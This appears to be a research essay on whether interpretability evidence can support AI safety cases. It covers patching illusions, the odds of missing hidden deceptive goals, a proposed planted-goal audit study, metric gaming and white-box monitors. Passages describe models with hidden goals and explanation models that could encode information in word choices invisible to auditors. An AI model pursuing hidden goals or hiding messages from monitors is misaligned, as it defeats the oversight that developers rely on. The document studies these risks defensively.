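- The causal claim is that a particular mechanism produced the behaviour.
- The absence claim is that the search missed no dangerous mechanism.
- The generalization claim is that the explanation will still hold on new inputs.

A circuit that reproduces 95 percent of a model's behaviour, averaged over 10,000 ordinary prompts, doesn't establish the causal claim, because it may produce the same answers in a different way from the intact model. It also doesn't establish the absence claim, because leaving out a dangerous mechanism that acts on one prompt in 10,000 lowers the average by at most 0.01 points if each prompt is scored from 0 to 100. For generalization, even 10,000 prompts without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses. That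 bound assumes that users write the same kind of prompts as the researchers did.

### Finding the cause

Researchers often test a mechanism with activation patching, which copies part of a model's activity from one run into another. Patching can change the output even if the intact model never uses the mechanism. Suppose one part of a model's activity is a pair of numbers (a, b). *a* is 1 after a male name and −1 after a female name, but it has no effect on later computation. *b* is always 0 in normal use, but the model would add it to the score for "he" if it changed.

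A researcher now takes the run with a female name, (−1, 0), and replaces its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the component from the run with a male name, (1, 0):

(−1, 0) − (−0.5, −0.5) + (0.5, 0.5) = (0, 1)

The model must be getting gender from somewhere other than the diagonal, because *a* has no effect on the answer and *b* carries no information about gender. The diagonal could be mistaken for the place where the model stores gender because the score for "he" rises by 1. Copying each number alone would have exposed the mistake, since neither copy would have changed anything. Checking whether *b* ever equals 1 in normal use would also have exposed it.

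Makelov, Lange and colleagues described illusions of this kind in 2024. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, use this finding to argue that validation differs from identification. A causal claim is identified when the evidence, together with stated assumptions, is enough to rule out rival causes. For activation patching, they name three assumptions: the proposed circuit includes every causal route, patching doesn't activate a dormant route, and the behavioural score captures the effect of interest. The example above violates the second assumption. A large patching effect can't show that this assumption holds, because in that example the dormant route produces the effect.

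Lin and Liu want papers to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and to name the strategy that supports it. The main text should number the assumptions, say what evidence would count against each one, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. A safety case needs such a list even more than a research paper does, because its reviewers must know what to test.

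Lin and Liu's evidence that researchers neglect identification assumptions is mixed. In ten hand-picked papers, one coder found no section devoted to these assumptions, and found that five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support without separating the two. Lin and Liu also report that none of the 30 papers in a larger audit had such a section. But the coders in that audit worked only from abstracts and basic publication details, which can't contain a section of the main text, so this result was guaranteed. The two coders also agreed poorly on how far papers disclosed assumptions (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.26). Lin and Liu attribute this to unclear papers, but an unclear coding rule would have the same effect. The recommendation doesn't depend on the audit, since the two-number example shows why a patching score needs assumptions.

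### Ruling out a missed mechanism

The absence claim is much harder to support than a causal claim, because it concerns everything researchers haven't found rather than something they have. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that researchers who find no deceptive circuit may have missed one, and that nobody knows whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of a model would be enough. Such percentages usually measure how much activity or performance an explanation accounts for, and a rarely used mechanism contributes little to either.

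One response in the discussion of that post is to run only the part of the model that people understand and discard the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. This avoids the absence claim, since nobody needs to know what the discarded part would have done. But people would have to be right about the part they kept, and it would have to work well enough to be worth using.

Otherwise, the strength of a clean search depends on how often the same search would find a dangerous mechanism that was there. Suppose that before the search there is a 5 percent chance that the model has a hidden goal, and that the method raises a false alarm on 10 percent of models without one. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden goal becomes:

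P(goal | nothing found) = 0.05 × (1 − D) / (0.05 × (1 − D) + 0.95 × 0.90)

Here D is the detection rate, the share of hidden goals that the search finds.

| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 0.06% |

If a method detects only 20 percent of hidden goals, finding none is very weak evidence that a model has none. A faithfulness score does not measure this detection rate, so it can support the claim that a model has no hidden goals only if methods that score higher also detect more of them.

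Researchers can estimate D, the detection rate, by planting goals and counting how many a method finds. If it finds 20 out of 20, D is at least 86 percent with 95 percent confidence, and finding 60 out of 60 raises that bound to 95 percent. These figures apply only to the kinds of goal planted. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25* reports that in Anthropic's 2025 auditing experiment, keyword searches worked only for auditors who knew what to look for. A test that tells auditors what kind of goal to expect will therefore overestimate D for goals nobody has thought of.

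### Predictions on new models

To support the generalization claim, researchers need to fix their predictions before they see the new cases. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers first derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it, and test it on models they have not examined. They then alter the mechanism by different amounts, with controls, to see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Finally, without adjusting any settings, they test whether the claim holds in unfamiliar conditions.

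Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, simple networks that process a sequence one step at a time. The mechanism involved dimensions of network activity that don't vary with the input. On 300 new networks, the registered rule had a precision of 97.8 percent and a recall of 92.0 percent. Altering the mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 attempts, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. If those 160 tests were independent, the true failure rate in such conditions is probably below 2 percent. The procedure also rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses, which is reassuring because a test that approves every hypothesis provides no evidence for any of them.

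Choosing a favourable threshold after seeing the results is a common reason for good scores that don't hold up, and registration prevents it. The precision would still be lower for a rarer property. If half of the 300 networks had the predicted property, a precision of 97.8 percent and a recall of 92.0 percent imply a false alarm rate of about 2 percent. With the same error rates, precision would fall to 31 percent if only 1 percent of models had the property. Reports of precision therefore need to include how common the property was.

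Bugaud proposes the procedure for claims about populations of models, but a safety case usually concerns one model. Developers can train 300 simple networks but not 300 frontier models. They could instead fine-tune 300 copies of one base model, but the copies would share any peculiarity of that base and so provide less evidence than 300 independent models.

### From a score to a decision

The psychologist Michael Kane treated validation as an argument made up of a chain of inferences, most fully in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The first inference goes from an observed performance to a score, the second from that score to a general score over all the conditions that might have been tested, the third from the general score to a property outside the test, and the fourth from that property to a decision. Each inference needs its own evidence, and strong evidence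 for one can't make up for a gap in another. The 87 percent faithfulness score of GPT-2 small's circuit for filling in names is a good test case.

**From performance to score.** The circuit's average logit difference is 3.10, which is 87 percent of the intact model's 3.56. But Miller and colleagues used other procedures on the same circuit and got scores below 0 and above 100 percent. To justify the inference from performance to score, researchers would have to choose a procedure before seeing the score and explain why it matches the claim.

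A safety case would need evidence that a score generalizes beyond the prompts tested, since a different sample would give a somewhat different result. The online guide Mechanistic Validity recommends bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the existing prompts and recalculates the score each time. In the guide's invented example, a circuit's recalculated scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from 75 to 99 percent. The circuit scores only 61 percent on reworded prompts. Bootstrapping would miss this drop because every new sample would contain the original wording.

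Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues published in 1972, deals with this by separating the sources of error. If V_w is the variance between wordings, V_p is the variance between prompts with the same wording, and a researcher uses *w* wordings with *n* prompts each, then:

error variance = V_w / w + V_p / (w × n)

Suppose V_w is 100 and V_p is 400, in squared percentage points. With 400 prompts in one wording, the error variance is 101, a standard deviation of about 10 points. With 400 prompts split evenly among four wordings, it is 26, a standard deviation of about 5 points. Adding more prompts in the original wording would make almost no difference.

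The inference from the general score to the real-world property is the weakest step in the chain for the name circuit. Researchers want to know whether the intact model uses this circuit to choose the name, but Geng and colleagues found that the score also depends on the replacement signals. A more precise score would not solve this problem, so researchers need evidence from a procedure that leaves the model intact.

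Even a perfect explanation of how a model fills in names would not justify deploying it. When the evidence is a search for hidden goals, the decision also depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose that deploying a model with a hidden goal would be 200 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Deployment is then worthwhile only if the chance of a hidden goal is below about 0.5 percent. With the numbers in the table above, a search that found nothing would justify deployment if the detection rate were 99 percent but not if it were 80 percent. No faithfulness metric has a threshold derived this way.

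### A checklist for circuit claims

Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* offers a broader framework, in which a claim that a component carries out a particular computation in a particular model must pass five kinds of test. The computation must be a coherent concept (construct validity), and the instrument must be trustworthy (measurement validity). Experiments must show that the component does the computing (internal validity), the result must hold in other conditions (external validity), and the description must not go beyond the evidence (interpretive validity).

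The result is a verdict that specifies the missing evidence and gives no overall score. This suits a safety case well because the remedy depends on what is missing. For example, a circuit tested on only one kind of prompt needs testing on more kinds, and a circuit with a vaguely defined function needs a better definition. According to the guide, a claim is only as strong as its weakest kind of support, and no published paper has yet met all five standards.

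The framework is less useful for the absence claim. It assesses claims that a component does something, not claims such as "this model contains no mechanism for deception." A developer could establish fifty circuits to the highest standard and still have no estimate of how many dangerous ones the search would miss. The guide's recommendation to report false alarms alongside detections would help if researchers applied it to whole models as well as to the components of a circuit.

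The guide's details also need checking before anyone copies them into a safety case. Many of its worked numbers are hypothetical, and some are inconsistent. In one hypothetical example, random directions score 0.38 and the component scores 0.48, but another page gives the random baseline as 0.44 and cites Sutter and colleagues. Elsewhere, a trained score of 0.78 and an untrained score of 0.44 appear next to a "gap" of 0.04, although the difference is 0.34. The guide states that Sutter and colleagues proved that flexible maps succeed on random networks, but their proof does not cover that claim. It credits Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure to a different paper, on structural probes. It is also inconsistent about whether "triangulated" is a higher or lower verdict than "mechanistically supported". These problems don't undermine the framework's five questions, which are more useful than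 its benchmarks.

### A study that could refute a metric

Most of the evidence so far tests one inference at a time. A single study could test whether a faithfulness metric predicts success at detecting hidden goals, using a design in which the metric could clearly fail.

Researchers would start with 240 fine-tuned models from several families. Half would have a planted goal, sometimes one that affects behaviour only in rare situations. The other half would get the same amount of similar training without the goal, so that auditors couldn't succeed just by detecting fine-tuning. Before any audit, the researchers would confirm that each planted goal changes the model's choices in situations absent from its training. They would develop the metric and fix every threshold on 120 models. The other 120 would come from different families, and half of them would have planted goals, of different types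 from those in the first 120.

The study would also need many interpretability tools, because it correlates scores across tools. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80 percent power takes about 29 tools, but concluding with confidence that a correlation is low takes more. Auditing each of the 120 held-out models with each of 90 tools, such as SAEs of different designs and quality, would take 10,800 audits, which is far too many for human teams but could be done by AI agents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the paper's interpretability tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without the model's training data.

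Each construct would have two measures:

| Construct | One procedure | Another procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The ablation score on trial | How much the explanation improves predictions of the model's answers to new, unaltered prompts |
| Plausibility | Ratings by people who see an answer and its explanation | Overlap with reasons that other people wrote for the answer |

Only the metric on trial uses ablation, so agreement between the two faithfulness measures couldn't come from a shared way of damaging the model. Campbell and Fiske's rules for a matrix of correlations then imply these predictions, which the researchers would register in advance:

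| Correlation of the ablation score with | If the metric is valid | Result that would count as refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in predictions | 0.5 or higher | 95% interval entirely below 0.3 |
| Detection of goals in held-out models | 0.5 or higher | 95% interval entirely below 0.3 |
| Either measure of plausibility | Well below both correlations above | Clearly higher than either of them |
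| Fluency of the explanation | Near zero when content is fixed | Score rises when only the wording improves |

The cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5 are judgements, and a developer who wanted to rely heavily on the metric should set them higher. With 90 tools, the interval falls entirely below 0.3 only if the observed correlation is below about 0.10. A result between 0.10 and 0.5 would be inconclusive and wouldn't justify using the metric in a safety case.

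A low correlation would show that the metric is invalid only if the other measures worked, so the study needs controls for them too. One good control is to swap explanations, as in Zaman and Srivastava's test. Researchers can take an explanation of a model with one planted goal and pair it with a copy of the same base model that has a different goal. Both faithfulness measures should score the explanation higher for its original model, and the plausibility ratings should barely change. An untrained model and random latents would serve as null controls for other factors that might raise the ablation score.

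For each tool, the study would report how many goals it found and how many it falsely reported. Suppose a tool finds 54 of the 60 goals in the held-out models and raises 6 false alarms on the 60 models without one. Its detection rate is 90 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 80 to 95 percent. Signal detection theory, which Mechanistic Validity recommends for circuits, combines the two rates into a measure of how well the tool separates the groups:

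d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.6. A tool that reported a goal in every model would find all 60 that have one but couldn't distinguish them from the models that don't. The safety case still needs both rates separately, because missing a goal and raising a false alarm have very different consequences.

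### Capability and fluency as rival explanations

General capability is the most serious rival construct in this study. A stronger language model may write better descriptions of latents, get higher scores on the metric, and also be a better auditor for reasons unrelated to the descriptions. The metric would then predict audit success without measuring faithfulness. If *x* is the metric, *y* is audit success and *c* is the capability of the model that writes the explanations, the correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of capability is:

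r(x, y | c) = (r_xy − r_xc × r_yc) / √((1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²))

Suppose the metric and audit success correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with capability at 0.7. Controlling for capability reduces the correlation between the metric and audit success to (0.50 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.02.

Adjusting for capability can be too harsh, because a more capable model may write more faithful explanations, and the adjustment would remove that improvement too. Researchers could better separate the effects of capability and faithfulness with an experiment that keeps the same explainer and auditor and changes only how accurate the explanations are. If the ablation score and audit success both fall as accuracy falls, differences in capability can't be the reason.

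Fluency matters more now that some tools describe a model's activity in ordinary sentences. In the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one copy of the language model under study turns a pattern of activity into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithfulness or interpretability. The first copy could already write fluently before this training, so a convincing sentence is very weak evidence that the description is right. The descriptions did become more informative during training, and the researchers used independent methods to check their findings from an audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

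Accurate reconstruction also does not establish what a description means to a human reader. The two copies could in principle use odd word choices as a code, much as Jacovi and Goldberg's selectors could signal an answer through the positions of the words they picked. Paraphrasing each description would test this. If reconstruction became much worse, part of the information was carried by the wording rather than the meaning, and a human auditor would not look for it there.

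### What happens when developers optimize the score

A metric that has passed every test so far can still stop working once developers use it to choose or train their methods. Selection alone causes some of this problem. If metric scores and true faithfulness are normally distributed with correlation *r*, and both are measured in standard deviations above average, then the expected faithfulness of the highest-scoring method is *r* times its expected score. The best of 100 methods scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so with a correlation of 0.3 its expected faithfulness is only about 0.75 standard deviations above average. Choosing that method is still better than choosing at random, but its score greatly overstates its faithfulness.

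Training on a metric can be worse, because it can produce explanations unlike any in the study that established the correlation. An ablation metric might reward an explanation for naming components whose removal disrupts the model in general. A method trained on that metric could learn to name the same components for every behaviour. Its scores would rise while its explanations became less informative, and evaluators could not detect this from the original correlation.

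The study should therefore have a second phase, in which several teams train tools to maximize the metric without seeing the other measures. If prediction and goal detection improve along with the ablation score, the metric has passed a hard test. If they get worse as the score rises, the metric is unsuitable as a training target, although it might still be useful for tools whose developers never optimized for it. A developer who cites the metric in a safety case should also disclose how often the team used it to select or train its tools, and keep at least one measure out of development.

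### Monitors as a second line of defence

Developers already use interpretability in safety work without evidence of this standard. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One of Anthropic's reasons for the change is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only the outputs and written reasoning may catch less. White-box monitors inspect the model's internal activity instead, but Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

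That limit is sensible, and outside assessments support it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. Barez and colleagues note a largely untested assumption, that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and recommend interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

A monitor in a secondary role has to catch problems that the other defences miss, but it doesn't have to support the absence claim on its own. Its average detection rate doesn't measure how well it does this. Suppose an output monitor catches 90 of 100 dangerous actions. A white-box monitor that catches 50 of the 100 might catch 5 of the remaining 10, or none if it detects only the obvious cases. Another white-box monitor that catches only 8 of the 100 would be more valuable if all 8 were among those 10.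 To support a safety case, developers should therefore measure a white-box monitor's detection rate on the cases that get past the output monitor. They will need many planted cases, because a good output monitor lets few through.
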